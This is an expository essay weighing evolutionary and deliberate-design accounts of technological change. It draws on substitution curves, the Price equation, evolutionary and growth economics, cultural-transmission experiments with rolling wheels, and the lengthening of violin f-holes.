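# Does technology evolve through economic competition, or do people steer it toward their goals?

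## What are the two accounts, and what evidence could tell them apart?

Economists, anthropologists, historians and philosophers explain technological change in two broad ways. According to the evolutionary account, technologies change through competition. New versions of a tool or method appear, some spread more than others, and those that spread become the models for the next round, so the result may be something nobody intended. According to the deliberate-design account, the choices that inventors, engineers, buyers and governments make, based on their purposes and knowledge, best explain why we have the machines we do.

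Suppose a bakery buys a mixing machine because the machine will earn back its price in two years. The owner has a goal, compares two models and picks one, which is a deliberate choice in the ordinary sense. The purchase is also a small act of selection. It gives money to one machine builder rather than another, and next year's mixers will look a little more like the one that sold. If the bakery across the street keeps kneading by hand and closes, the old method loses a user, though nobody set out to abolish it. All of this fits both accounts, so showing that people act on purpose doesn't refute the evolutionary account, nor does showing that firms compete refute its rival.

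In *The Cultural Evolution of Technology and Science*, Mesoudi, Laland and colleagues (2013) define technology as "goal-oriented shared knowledge together with its external means". An example is the bow and arrow for killing at a distance, along with the know-how for making and using it. An idea is any piece of such knowledge that one person can learn from another. Variation means that different versions exist side by side, and selection means that some of them spread more than others. Retention means that versions that have spread are copied again in the next round, by teaching, imitation or manufacture. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science treats this social transmission as a form of inheritance parallel to genetic inheritance.

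Both sides agree that technology is, by definition, made for a purpose. They disagree about how much that purpose explains how technology evolves. New versions can come from accidents and copying errors as well as from invention, and inventors often refine or recombine what they already have. Medieval shipwrights, for instance, probably adapted the door hinge to hang rudders.

### Selection without a planner

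In June 1863, four years after *On the Origin of Species* was published, the English writer Samuel Butler argued that machines evolve too, in a letter to The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. *Darwin Among the Machines* traced the pocket watch back to the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century. It said that "subservience to the use of man" does for machines what natural selection does for plants and animals, which means that people do the selecting. Yet Butler expected their many useful improvements to lead to the supremacy of machines, an outcome none of those people wanted, and he ended by calling for every machine to be destroyed.

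Butler's comparison needs an exact statement of what natural selection requires. The biologist Richard Lewontin supplied the most influential one. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, set out three conditions:

1. Variation: the individuals in a population differ in form, physiology and behaviour.
2. Differential fitness: the different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates in different environments.
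3. Heredity: there is a correlation between parents and offspring in how much each contributes to future generations.

While these conditions hold, the population evolves. Lewontin did not require a particular mechanism of inheritance or a particular reason for the difference in success, and he said that cultural inheritance would suffice. Selection does not require scarcity either. If two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use and one divides faster, they still undergo selection, although neither takes anything from the other.

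Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, apply Lewontin's three conditions to products on a market. In the bakery trade, mixers differ in price, speed and how often they break down. Bakers reorder some models and drop others, and the next model keeps most of the parts of the one that sold. All three conditions hold, whether the bakers choose carefully or just copy their neighbours, because, as Boudry and Friederich stress, the conditions don't specify where new versions come from or who selects them. This has let writers apply the idea of selection to very different things. The economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter applied it to the routines of firms, and the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks has used Lewontin's conditions to argue that AI systems will undergo natural selection.

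A small advantage is enough for a new method to overtake an old one, even if no one intends it to. Suppose 1% of users have the new method, so that its odds against the old one are 1 to 99, and those odds rise by 5% each round, where a round might be a year or a product generation. To reach half of all users, the odds must grow 99-fold, which takes ln 99 / ln 1.05, or about 94 rounds. At 20% a round, it takes about 25. The change may hardly be noticed for a long time, because at 5% a round the new method still has only about a tenth of users after fifty rounds.

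Many real takeovers have this shape. Fisher and Pry (1971), in *A simple substitution model of technological change*, proposed a model in which the odds of a new technology against the old one grow at a constant rate. If f is the new technology's market share, t the date and h the date at which it holds half the market, then

f / (1 − f) = e^(c(t − h))

where c sets the speed. The share follows an S-shaped curve, and the odds, plotted on a logarithmic scale, form a straight line. Peterka and Fleck (1978), in *The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model*, list the 17 substitutions that Fisher and Pry plotted. The time from 10% to 90% of the market runs from 8.25 years, for detergent against soap in Japan, to 58 years for synthetic against natural rubber. Going from 10% to 90% multiplies the odds by 81, so these times amount to growth in the odds of roughly 70% and 8%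 a year.

Why the curve fits is harder to explain. Fleck derives it from many small, causally unrelated decisions, and compares the spread of a technology, as people pick up habits from each other, with the spread of an infection. Peterka derives it from firms investing for profit, reasoning that an industry has to earn money to expand and that the more profitable technology will grow faster. The data are too coarse to distinguish between the two accounts' predictions.

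### Design with a purpose

Such a curve doesn't explain where a mixer or a detergent came from. Somebody wanted one, and often worked out beforehand how it would behave. The aeroplane is good evidence for the deliberate-design account. Bradshaw and Lienert, of the Institute of Cognitive Science at the University of Colorado, count at least 100 designs that people built and tested between 1799, when George Cayley first described fixed-wing aircraft, and 1909, when practical machines flew at the Reims air show. Progress was slow and sporadic, and some of the tests killed the pilot. The Wright brothers developed their first aeroplane in four years, and no other inventor matched their steady pace. If invention were mainly a matter of trying variants and keeping the ones that fly, the other inventors, who built most of those machines, should have succeeded first.

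*Flying bicycles* (2005) describes how the Wright brothers used a mental model of one part, such as the wing, to build a theory of another, such as the propeller, and looked for counterexamples to arguments. Four years of steady improvement by the same two people is hard to explain by luck. A sceptic can argue that with a hundred designs in play, some team was bound to look brilliant afterwards, but that might explain only a single lucky machine.

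People also use foresight when they choose among technologies. The baker reads the specifications, asks for a trial and calculates the payback. A government can ban a mixer that cuts off fingers, or pay to develop one that no baker would buy yet. Boudry and Friederich think guiding selection matters more than guiding invention, because even if new versions arose at random, intelligent selectors would decide what kinds of things the process produced.

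Someone on the evolutionary side will reply that these selectors are not free to choose as they like. A baker who prefers kneading by hand can keep doing so only as long as customers will pay for it. But what customers will pay for depends on their tastes and on wage laws and safety rules, which people also made. The two sides are then arguing about whether a different technology would have won if the people involved had wanted something else.

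### Three questions in place of one

"Steering" technology covers several things, and the dispute is easier to handle as three questions:

1. How much foresight goes into new versions?
2. What decides which versions spread?
3. Does what spreads serve human goals?

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. For example, an engineer may predict a mixer's performance precisely, bakeries may buy it only because their rivals have, and the town may end up with cheaper bread and fewer jobs.

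**Foresight.** It is tempting to read a well-made tool as proof of a clever maker or, for someone raised on Darwin, of a long history of selection. Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, explains why neither inference is safe. He uses an equation due to George Price:

w̄ · Δz̄ = cov(w, z) + E_w(Δz)

Here z is a trait, such as the weight of dough a mixer can take, and Δz̄ is the change in its average from one round to the next. Each version leaves w copies, and w̄ is the average of w. The covariance term measures selection and is positive when mixers with a larger z leave more copies. The last term is the average change during copying, weighted by the number of copies, and is positive when builders give each new mixer a slightly larger z than the one it copies. The equation is an identity and predicts nothing, but it separates the effect of selection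 from the effect of changes made during copying.

Suppose half the dough mixers in a town hold 10 kilos and half hold 12, for an average of 11. If owners order three large mixers for each small one and the builders copy exactly, the next round averages 11.5. If owners order both sizes equally and the builders add half a kilo to every machine, the average is also 11.5. If owners prefer the small, cheap mixers by three to one but the builders add a whole kilo to each machine, the average is still 11.5. Nettle simulated the same three situations with 1,000 singers whose songs became simpler over 20 generations. The three graphs of the average look almost identical, although selection drove the change in the first, was absent from the second and worked against it in the third, so a record of steady improvement is not by itself evidence for either account.

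Measuring the terms separately requires counting descendants. Nettle doubts that anyone can do this for much of culture, because people influence one another back and forth and nobody is simply the ancestor. Counting is easier for machines in one respect, because firms keep sales records. But companies borrow from many earlier products, including their rivals', so a machine may have too many parents to fit in a family tree.

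The copying term does not measure foresight either. Nettle's singers simplify their songs because they forget bits of them. In laboratory chains, each participant reproduces what the previous one produced, and no version can outcompete another. Grammatical regularity and musical rhythm still emerge quickly. Crediting design requires evidence that the makers intended the change and knew what it would do, such as calculations made in advance, forecasts that later tests confirm, or large departures from earlier models that work at an early attempt. The evolutionary account gains support if makers cannot say why an improvement works, or are wrong about it, and if progress depends more on the number of trials than on the state of theory.

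Random copying error can explain some changes in technology without either account. A toolmaker copying a stone point typically does not notice a difference in shape of less than about 3%, and such errors accumulate over generations. Mesoudi and colleagues cite work showing that the sizes of Clovis points, made in North America near the end of the last ice age, changed about as much as random copying error would produce without selection or intention. Other artefacts changed in ways that copying error cannot explain, and those are the cases that could help tell the two accounts apart.

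Evidence about selection is most useful where people's aims differ or change partway through. If the same version of a technology wins under owners and governments with different aims, and those who hold out against it lose their customers or their wars, that supports the evolutionary account. If a technology's spread changes course when those in charge change the criterion that decides which version spreads, that favours deliberate design.

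Fisher and Pry's data contain examples of both competition and deliberate steering. The points furthest from their curve are for synthetic rubber, which deviated because of a large wartime effort to promote it. Steel is harder to interpret. Peterka and Fleck think the Soviet figures suggest that the model may also hold in planned economies, but the curve doesn't show whether the planners chose the better furnace themselves or had little choice because the rest of the industrial world was changing over.

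The curve is also better at projecting a takeover already under way than at predicting a new one. Cesare Marchetti, whose work prompted Peterka's, used American data from before 1940 to project oil's share of energy consumption to 1970 with an error below one percent. But in Fleck's version of the theory, the critical parameters have to come from measurements made after the takeover has started, so the theory can't be used to predict the winner beforehand. Peterka hoped to calculate them from an economic assessment of the new technology.

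Whether the winning technologies serve human goals depends on whose goals we mean. The inventor of the mixer may want sales, or only a machine that works. Its users want lower costs or lighter work. Society's collective goals, meaning what everyone affected would choose together, may include safe bread and jobs in the town. Private gain and collective goals can easily diverge. The first bakery to buy a mixer earns more. Once every bakery has one, the price of bread falls and the advantage disappears, but no single bakery can afford to give up its machine. Customers are better off, the bakers may be no better off than before, and the kneaders are out of work.

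Boudry and Friederich accept that market competition can produce outcomes no participant intended, but they also give an example of competition aligning with the public interest. Airlines competed for passengers while flying became much safer, because passengers cared about safety, regulators demanded it, and an airline with a serious safety lapse could lose its reputation and even go out of business.

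Whether a technology's effects are good or bad is weak evidence for either account, because customers can spread a beneficial technology by buying it even if nobody planned the benefit, and a planner can cause harm on purpose. The evolutionary account would gain support if a technology kept spreading even though the people it affected knew they would collectively prefer another. Evidence for deliberate design would be a case where those people noticed the harm and agreed on a remedy, and the technology then changed.

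## How do economists explain new technology without a planner?

Economists have two families of theory about technical change, and only one of them is evolutionary, in the sense that it relies on selection. In that family, the market sorts firms by their results, and the firms' intentions hardly matter. In the other, technology improves because firms pay for research that they expect to be profitable. People probably confuse the two because neither requires a planner who decides where technology as a whole should go.

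### Survival without foresight

Armen Alchian, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, took the selection argument about as far as it can go. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) argued that the standard textbook assumption of his time, that firms maximise profit, gives an owner no guidance under uncertainty. Each option has a range of possible results, and the ranges overlap. A cheap oven may bring a modest profit with little risk, while an expensive one brings a higher profit on average but some chance of ruin, so it makes no sense to ask which of the two "maximises profit".

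In Alchian's view, firms that realise a profit survive and firms that make losses disappear, whatever their owners were thinking. He imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, when only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where the traffic will be once the tanks run dry, even though no traveller showed any foresight. If the petrol supply moves to another road, some of the travellers stranded there can drive on, so the pattern of traffic changes although no driver has changed route.

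The same reasoning applies to the choice of technique. Suppose wages rise, and every businessman in a survey says he has not adjusted his workforce. Firms that happen to use more machinery and less labour now have lower costs than the rest, so more of them survive, and the average firm becomes more mechanised. For example, a rise in wages could increase the share of bread made with dough mixers even if no baker decided to buy one.

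Alchian first assumed that businesses act at random, which he did not believe, to show what selection can do alone. He then added people who seek profit, copy what successful firms seem to be doing, and try things out. In this account, imitation corresponds to heredity, innovation (sometimes only a lucky copying error) to mutation, and profit to natural selection.

He also warned against inferring skill from survival, using an example from the mathematician Émile Borel. A million pairs of Parisians toss coins, once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the player who won the first toss loses that lead. About a hundred pairs will still be playing after ten years. A century-old company may have survived through the same kind of luck, and nobody can rule that out without knowing how many companies started and what risks they took.

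A firm only has to do better than its actual rivals to succeed under this kind of selection. The market can pick the best technique that somebody has tried, but that may be far from the best one possible.

### When does success accumulate?

Milton Friedman drew a stronger conclusion in a 1953 essay on method. He argued that economists may treat firms as if they maximised profit, much as a physicist may treat a falling body as if it fell in a vacuum, because natural selection among firms will bring about the result that the assumption predicts. Economists then don't have to examine what happens inside the firm. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory*, Manne and Zywicki (2014) read Alchian as also permitting "as if" models. Alchian himself was more guarded, writing that an economist "may be pushing his luck too far" in arguing that firms will converge on the action they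 would have chosen with perfect foresight.

The philosopher Jon Elster proposed a useful test for arguments of this sort in *Explaining Technical Change* (1983). Someone who explains a practice by an intention must say what a person wanted and believed, while someone who explains it by its benefits rather than an intention must identify a feedback mechanism through which those benefits keep the practice going. The claim "mixers are common because they are profitable" does neither. It becomes an explanation if bakers bought mixers to save on wages, or if bakeries that had mixers for whatever reason grew while the others closed.

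Sidney Winter examined Friedman's feedback mechanism in his 1964 doctoral dissertation at Yale. Winter (2016), in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research*, recalls that he built simple models of an industry under selection and found that Friedman's conclusion depended on several assumptions Friedman had not mentioned. Winter also objected that Alchian had neglected inheritance. Profit can favour a good method over the long run only if the firms that use it keep using it, or if others can identify and copy it.

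Selection spreads a good method only if firms keep their methods over time. Suppose bakeries with a good method make half the bread in a town and grow by 20% a year, while the others don't grow. If every bakery keeps its method, the good one accounts for 86% of the trade after ten years. If every bakery instead picks its method by coin toss each year, the good one will still have about half the trade after ten years, even though the bakeries using it grew faster every year. Competition must also be strong enough to hurt firms with bad methods. Where firms have few rivals and customers have nowhere else to go, a bad method can last for decades.

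Friedman's shortcut may therefore work in some trades and fail in others. Winter thinks economists could use a good theory of the firm to tell which. He compares economics unfavourably with physics, where a discrepancy of about 40 arc seconds per century in Mercury's orbit helped to overturn Newton's theory.

Edith Penrose, who studied the growth of firms, attacked Alchian on different grounds in 1952, arguing that firms, unlike genes, have intentions. Levallois, in *Why were biological analogies in economics “a bad thing”?*, shows that she had two objections. First, the conscious pursuit of profit is a main cause of what firms do, so an analogy that leaves it out explains the wrong thing. Second, attributing the growth of firms to laws of nature gives it an "aura of 'naturalness'", which draws attention away from ethics and public policy. She cited John D. Rockefeller, who had defended the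 growth of large businesses as the survival of the fittest.

Her first complaint is only partly fair to Alchian, who never denied that businessmen have purposes, only that the market's test depends on them. People who share a purpose can also disagree about how to achieve it, so there has to be some way of choosing between their methods. Nelson's *Theorizing About Economic Change* gives an example from the historian of engineering Walter Vincenti. Around 1930, aircraft designers knew they could improve how planes carried their wheels. They knew of several possible solutions but not which was best, and they disagreed about which to pursue. Retractable wheels won out after the alternatives were tried.

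Penrose's second complaint is harder to answer. In the story of the travellers, somebody decided where to put the petrol stations. An economist predicting the traffic takes their location as given, but a government could move them. Later in life, Penrose became friendlier to evolutionary economics and told the economist Geoffrey Hodgson that she had revised her opinion.

### A simulated economy of routines

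Winter still needed something that firms keep from year to year, which could serve as the inheritance that Alchian's argument lacked. He found it in the routine, a firm's regular way of doing things, such as setting a price, making dough or deciding when to look for a new machine. Researchers at what is now Carnegie Mellon University, led by Richard Cyert, James March and Herbert Simon, had watched how companies work. They found that managers made day-to-day choices of inputs, output and prices by following standard procedures and solving problems locally, rather than working out the best option each time.

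Winter and Richard Nelson, who had been colleagues at the RAND Corporation, built routines into a model of a whole economy in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). Silverberg and Verspagen (1995), in *Evolutionary Theorizing on Economic Growth*, describe how it runs:

1. Every firm makes the same product, using a technique that needs a fixed amount of labour and a fixed amount of capital for each unit of output.
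2. A firm that earns at least 16% on its capital carries on as before. A firm that earns less starts to search.
3. Chance decides what kind of search it makes. It may look for an undiscovered technique, with better odds of finding one close to its own, or it may look for a technique to imitate, with better odds of finding one that already produces a large share of output.
4. The firm adopts what it finds only if it expects a higher return, and its estimate may be wrong.
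5. Firms pay dividends, allow for wear and tear, and invest the rest of their profits in more capital. Firms that make losses shrink.
6. An outsider that discovers a technique promising more than 16% enters the industry with a probability of one in four.

Wages depend on how much labour all the firms together want to hire, so each firm's hiring affects the others. Suppose a baker has £200 invested in equipment and pays £60 in wages for every £100 of bread, ignoring flour and wear. She earns £40 on £200, or 20%. A neighbour with a mixer has £250 invested, pays £40 in wages and earns 24%, but the baker is satisfied with her return and does not look for a better method. When wages rise by a fifth, her wage bill goes up to £72 and her return drops to 14%, so she starts looking. If she comes across the mixer, which now returns 20.8%, she adopts it. She acts on purpose throughout, but the only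 foresight she needs is a rough comparison of two rates of return.

The authors wanted to show that such firms could generate the growth of a real economy. In 1957 Robert Solow had analysed American data for the first half of the twentieth century and shown that the accumulation of capital could not, by itself, account for the growth of income per head. Solow used an aggregate production function, an equation for the output of the whole economy:

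Y = A · K^α · L^(1 − α)

Y is output, K capital, L labour and α the share of income that goes to capital. A stands for technology, which had to account for most of the growth in output per worker. An economy moves along the production function when it buys more machines of a known kind and shifts the function when it learns something new. The Nelson–Winter model replaces the aggregate function with individual firms that use different techniques.

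Nelson and Winter calibrated their model to Solow's data and ran it sixteen times, once for each combination of high and low values of four settings: how far firms search from what they know, how much they imitate, how much they pay in dividends, and how strongly local search leans towards saving labour. The simulated paths of output, capital, labour and wages resembled the American figures in a broad, qualitative way. The differences between runs also made economic sense. Technical change was faster when firms searched further from what they knew and slower when they paid more in dividends, and industries were less concentrated when firms imitated more.

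The resemblance does little to show which theory is right, because Solow's theory fits the same data through different causes. Silverberg and Verspagen point out that an aggregate production function can fit well even when the behavior of individual firms contradicts it. They also object that the test relies on a single dataset, from before the productivity slowdown of the 1970s. In the model, firms can never learn a better rule for searching, and they can change the technique of their whole capital stock without buying a new machine.

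The simulation shows that realistic-looking growth can come from firms with hardly any foresight. It also meets Elster's standard for an explanation that doesn't rely on intentions, because it includes every step of the feedback. A better technique raises profit, profit pays for expansion, and expansion makes the technique more common and easier to imitate.

### Research as an investment

In the Nelson–Winter model, firms discover techniques one by one from a fixed pool. Nobody in the model creates that pool, so the theory does not explain where new knowledge comes from. Solow's theory did not explain this either, and Naudé (2026), in *To Infinity and Beyond!*, a critical review of growth theory, describes Solow's technology as manna from heaven. The second family of theories began as an attempt to explain the source of new technology.

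Growth depends on new technology because capital has diminishing returns. If the exponent on capital, α, is one third, doubling the machinery per worker raises output per worker by 26%. Doubling it again adds another 26% but costs twice as much as the first doubling. An economy that only adds more of the same machines eventually stops growing.

Paul Romer's answer, published in 1990, was that people produce ideas for pay. Working out the design of a mixer is expensive, while copying the design costs next to nothing, and any number of bakeries can use it at once. Economists call such a good non-rival. If anyone could copy the design on the day it appeared, no firm would recover the cost of making it. A patent gives the inventor a monopoly and with it a reason to pay for the research. In simple form, the new ideas that appear in a period are

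ΔA = λ · S · A

where S is the number of researchers, λ is their productivity and A is the stock of ideas they can build on. Dividing by A gives a growth rate of λ · S, so a constant number of researchers produces constant growth, for ever. That result depends on an assumption, that new ideas become easier to find in exact proportion to the stock of old ones, and attempts to forecast AI with equations of this type stand or fall partly on it.

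In Romer's model, each idea is a new kind of input that works alongside the old ones. If α, the exponent on each input, is one third, spreading the same total quantity of inputs over twice as many kinds raises output by about 59%, because using less of each kind limits diminishing returns. Old inputs never become obsolete, and every innovation is beneficial. If anything, there is too little research, because inventors cannot charge for everything that others learn from them.

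Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt changed this in 1992 by building obsolescence into the theory. They took up what Joseph Schumpeter had called creative destruction, in which new products ruin the firms that made the old ones. Each technology in their model stands on a rung of a quality ladder. A firm pays for research in the hope of reaching the next rung, where it can take the market from the incumbent and collect monopoly profits until another firm does the same to it. The economy then grows at the rate

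g = λ · z · ln γ

Here z is the share of the population engaged in research, λz is the average number of innovations a year, and γ is the factor by which each innovation raises quality. If an innovation arrives every five years on average and each raises quality by 10%, growth is 0.2 × ln 1.1, or about 1.9% a year.

The rewards in this model can lead firms to spend too much or too little on research. A mixer only 2% better than the leading one might capture the incumbent's whole market. The newcomer's gain would then be mostly the incumbent's loss, so firms may spend too much pursuing such gains. They may also spend too little, because whoever makes the next improvement will build on their work without paying for it. In later work, Aghion and colleagues found that innovation first rises with competition and then falls. Closely matched firms innovate to escape their rivals, but when competition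 is so fierce that imitators can wipe out the reward, firms stop trying. Patent law and competition policy can therefore change how much research firms do, and the theory of directed technical change extends the argument to the kind of research they do.

This theory also involves selection, since firms with outdated products lose customers and may close. It differs from the Nelson–Winter model in why a firm starts looking for new technology. Suppose a government credibly promises to buy a million electric ovens in five years. An Aghion–Howitt firm would compare the expected reward with the cost of research and might begin at once. A Nelson–Winter firm wouldn't start looking until its own return fell below 16%. The way research budgets respond to announcements, before any money arrives, would therefore be better evidence about the two theories than another curve of national output.

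Elster's standard requires a theory of purposeful research to specify what firms want and believe. It is plausible that they want profit, but the model also assumes that they know the odds of success, the size of the next step and the value of the market. Alchian's objection about uncertainty applies most strongly to research. The Carnegie findings are less relevant here because they concern routine decisions about prices and output. Winter himself thinks it plausible that the profit motive is strongest at the top of a company, where someone has to approve a research laboratory. The theory's claim that firms do research for profit is therefore better supported than its claim that they work out the right amount.

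### Where the supply of ideas came from

Neither growth equation explains why there are researchers, or why sustained growth began only around 1800, although people had been inventing things for many thousands of years. The economic historian Joel Mokyr looks for the answer in culture. In his account, as Naudé summarises it, Europeans influenced by Francis Bacon and Isaac Newton came to believe that knowledge of nature could improve human life. In eighteenth-century Britain this belief became what Mokyr calls an Industrial Enlightenment. Members of scientific and literary societies published and shared what they knew, much of it mechanical knowledge that craftsmen could use. Printing had made useful knowledge cheaper to obtain. Science improved technology, which in turn improved science through better instruments such as microscopes.

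Mokyr's work does not fit neatly into either family. Beliefs about progress are a kind of purpose, and they led people to look for improvements deliberately. Yet Nelson counts Mokyr among those who hold that technology evolves. The two positions are compatible because a culture can lead people to make more attempts without determining which succeed.

Other historians give ideas less credit. Coal had become the dominant fuel in England by the middle of the seventeenth century, and some regard the Industrial Revolution as mainly a revolution in energy, which freed time for science and education. Naudé points to the seizure of common land and the violence of colonial trade. The India Forum's *Innovation as Destiny* similarly objects to silence about the wealth that European powers took from their colonies through ports like Glasgow. These objections make it hard to say how much growth a change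 in beliefs would have produced without the coal and the colonies, though they don't refute Mokyr.

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gave the 2025 Nobel memorial prize in economics to Mokyr, Aghion and Howitt "for having explained innovation-driven economic growth". In a February 2026 discussion paper published by IZA, a network of labour economists, Naudé argues that the laureates reduce the goal of innovation to economic growth and avoid explaining why more growth is desirable. He also notes that people were inventive long before incomes began to rise rapidly, and that mainstream economists tend to dismiss this earlier inventiveness.

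Naudé's criticism does not describe the models accurately. Firms in the Aghion–Howitt model seek monopoly profits, and growth is a by-product that the economist measures but nobody in the model aims for. Naudé also credits Aghion and Howitt with showing that an innovation can harm the losers more than it helps the winners. His criticism is stronger against governments and prize committees that judge innovation by how much growth it brings, and so treat growth as its purpose.

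His paper complicates the criticism by citing the economist Hans Christoph Binswanger, who argued that survival under capitalism requires growth. Firms borrow to innovate and must repay their lenders from future sales, so an economy of such firms must either expand or contract. If Binswanger is right, persuading economists to value something other than growth would change little, because lenders would still decide which firms could afford to innovate.

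## How well do inventors understand what they are improving?

A firm in Nelson and Winter's model can adopt a better machine without knowing why it is better. Real inventors may know more. Someone who understands a machine can predict what a change will do before spending money on it, instead of having to make the change to find out. Psychologists have tried to measure this understanding in the laboratory using a wheel with movable weights, and a group of engineers has looked for signs of it in old violins.

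### Faster wheels, the same test scores

In 2019 Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi published an experiment with students in Lille, France. A wheel with four spokes rolled down a sloping track one metre long. Each spoke carried a weight that the student could set at any of twelve positions, which allows 12⁴ = 20,736 possible wheels. Weights close to the axle give the wheel a low moment of inertia, so it gains speed easily. Moving weights outwards at the top and on the downhill side shifts the centre of mass and gives the wheel a better start, but it also raises the inertia, so the fastest wheel is a compromise.

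The students worked in 14 chains of five. Each student had five attempts, and everyone after the first saw the previous student's last two settings and their speeds. On their final attempt, the first students in the chains averaged 123.6 metres an hour (about 29 seconds for the metre), and the fifth students averaged 145.7 (about 25 seconds). The best possible wheel reached about 154, so after four handovers the students had closed roughly seven tenths of the gap between the first students' average and the maximum.

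The students then predicted which wheel in each of ten pairs would win. The first students in each chain got 4.60 right on average, and the fifth students got 4.47. Random guessing would give 3.3, because "no difference" was a third possible answer. The students therefore understood something, but those at the end of a chain understood no more than those at the start, even though their wheels were much faster.

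In 14 further chains, each student also wrote a short theory for the next student. Wheel speeds rose at about the same rate as before, and understanding barely changed. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, only six received one that covered both inertia and the centre of mass. Those whose theory covered only one of the two did better on questions about that one and worse on questions about the other. A student who reads that the weights should sit near the axle mostly builds balanced wheels, and so rarely sees how an unbalanced wheel performs.

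### Were the students tinkering at random?

The anthropologist Olivier Morin objects in Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* that "learners do not tinker at random to produce pointless techniques". He points out that students in the experiment avoided settings that would have reduced both acceleration and speed. The experimenters had also noticed this and agreed that good intuitions probably sped up the improvement. Boyd still thinks the evidence, on balance, favours accumulated copying over individual cleverness.

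A more damaging reply, about the test itself, came from François Osiurak's group in Lyon. Osiurak and Reynaud (2020), in *The elephant in the room*, had argued that technology accumulates mainly because people can reason about how physical objects behave, which they call technical reasoning. The group noticed that "no difference" was never the right answer in the Lille test. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, the group's own account, explains that a student who expected the three answers to come up equally often would have lost about a third of the points. The group built its own wheel and wrote new tests without that option. This time, understanding rose along with speed.

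Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, repeated the task in Gothenburg with 18 chains of five students. They also dropped the "no difference" answer, yet scores on the picture test rose only slightly, so that answer can't be the whole reason why the Lille and Lyon results differ. The students' written theories did improve over the first four generations, and better theories were associated with faster wheels. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the picture test is flawed, because students practise building wheels but are tested on comparing them. But every student after the first had read a predecessor's theory and could copy a good explanation just as they could copy a good wheel setting. A better theory in the fourth generation therefore doesn't show that the fourth student could have worked it out.

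In *Social learning preserves both useful and useless theories by canalizing learners' exploration* (2025), Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues gave each of 160 students one of four theories about a wheel and gave 40 others none. After five attempts with exact feedback, 45% of the students who had received the correct theory wrote it down, while nobody in the group without a theory had arrived at it. Of the students who had received a useless theory about horizontal and vertical weights, 30% still wrote it down, though nobody in the group without a theory did. All the groups tried almost five different settings on average, so the theories changed which settings students tried rather than how many.

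Professional engineers can get stuck in the same way. Derex and colleagues describe early aircraft gas turbines in which the blades were attached so close to the hot part of the airfoil that heat reached the disc holding them. Engineers coped by using a dense, expensive and less reliable steel. It took them almost ten years to find the simple remedy of moving the attachment point further away.

The most direct test is in *The roles of cultural transmission and causal reasoning in the cultural evolution of technology*, an undated manuscript by Saral, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Derex that reports two experiments with 900 participants in chains of five. Some participants adjusted a digital wheel and watched it roll. Others moved four unlabelled sliders and earned exactly what the same settings would have earned on the wheel. For the rest, the experimenters assigned payments to the slider settings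 at random, so there was nothing to understand.

Earnings rose from one generation to the next in every group, including the one with random payments. On average, the best of five random settings beats about 83% of all possible settings, and the best of twenty-five beats about 96%, so a chain improves as long as people tend to pass on the good ones. Participants still earned more when the sliders followed the physics of the wheel. In the first experiment, they started with an advantage by luck, because people like symmetrical settings and symmetrical wheels always roll. When the experimenters changed the task so that symmetry no longer helped, their advantage remained but came mostly from the first three generations. Knowing that the task involved a wheel made no measurable difference to earnings.

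Reasoning therefore helps people find a promising range of designs quickly, but improvement can continue without it. It is less certain how far this applies to real tools. In support, Saral and colleagues cite interviews with bow makers among the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, who seem to have a limited understanding of what makes a bow efficient. Högberg and colleagues object that hunters handle bows for a lifetime, whereas the students spent about half an hour at a computer and never touched the wheel. The students also could not invent something else to send down the track. The experiments involve improving an existing device, which is the part of technical change where one would expect understanding to matter least.

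### Louder violins

Violin makers worked with real instruments and had centuries to improve them. *The evolution of air resonance power efficiency in the violin* (Nia, Jain and colleagues, 2015) examines the holes in the front of the instrument, which let the air inside vibrate and strengthen the low notes. Tenth-century fiddles had round holes. Later instruments had half-circles, then c-shaped holes, and by the sixteenth century the violin had f-shaped holes.

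Air flows through a hole mainly along its edge, so little passes through the middle of a large round hole. The conductance C measures how easily air moves through the hole, and for a given shape it is proportional to the perimeter. The sound power at this resonance grows roughly as C^1.7. An f-hole has about three times the perimeter of a circle with the same area and about 1.5 times the conductance. Since 1.5^1.7 is about 2, the change in shape from a circle to an f-hole alone roughly doubled the power.

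The f-holes then became about 30% longer over two centuries, according to measurements of 470 violins from the Amati, Stradivari and Guarneri workshops in Cremona, Italy. By the same rule, that increase would give about 56% more power (1.3^1.7 ≈ 1.56). Nia and colleagues estimate about 60% when they also include changes in the thickness of the wood and the size of the body.

No maker could have calculated any of this. Even Lord Rayleigh, the nineteenth-century physicist, had an exact solution only for circles and ellipses. Could it have happened by accident? A craftsman never cuts two holes exactly alike. If a workshop copies its loudest violin, and the loudest tends to have the longest holes, the holes will lengthen even though nobody means to lengthen them. The fastest rate at which this can happen is

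(expected longest hole among N violins − average hole) / years per generation

This is the selection term of the Price equation in the special case where only the top instrument is copied. Suppose a workshop cuts holes to a 70-millimetre pattern, with a standard deviation of 2 millimetres, and every ten years takes the louder of two violins as its new pattern. The longer of two holes will exceed the average by about 1.1 millimetres, so accident and selection together can add up to about 0.11 millimetres a year. Growth of 30% over two hundred years would be about 0.105 millimetres a year, just under that limit. Nia and colleagues also think accident is unlikely to explain changes faster than one standard deviation per generation, which here is 0.2 millimetres a year. Using real measurements instead of these invented figures, they found that the changes in Cremona were slow enough for accident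 to explain.

That doesn't show that accident did explain them. A maker who deliberately drew a new template every ten years, each a millimetre longer than the last, would produce nearly the same rate. The limit also depends on how many violins the workshop chose from, and it almost triples with ten instead of two. Slow change therefore can't be used as evidence against design, although very fast change, as in some radical violins of the nineteenth century, can be evidence against accident. *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection* treats the slow pace as a sign that no sudden insight or preconceived plan was at work. The pace may well rule out a sudden leap, but a cautious maker can also carry out a good idea in small steps.

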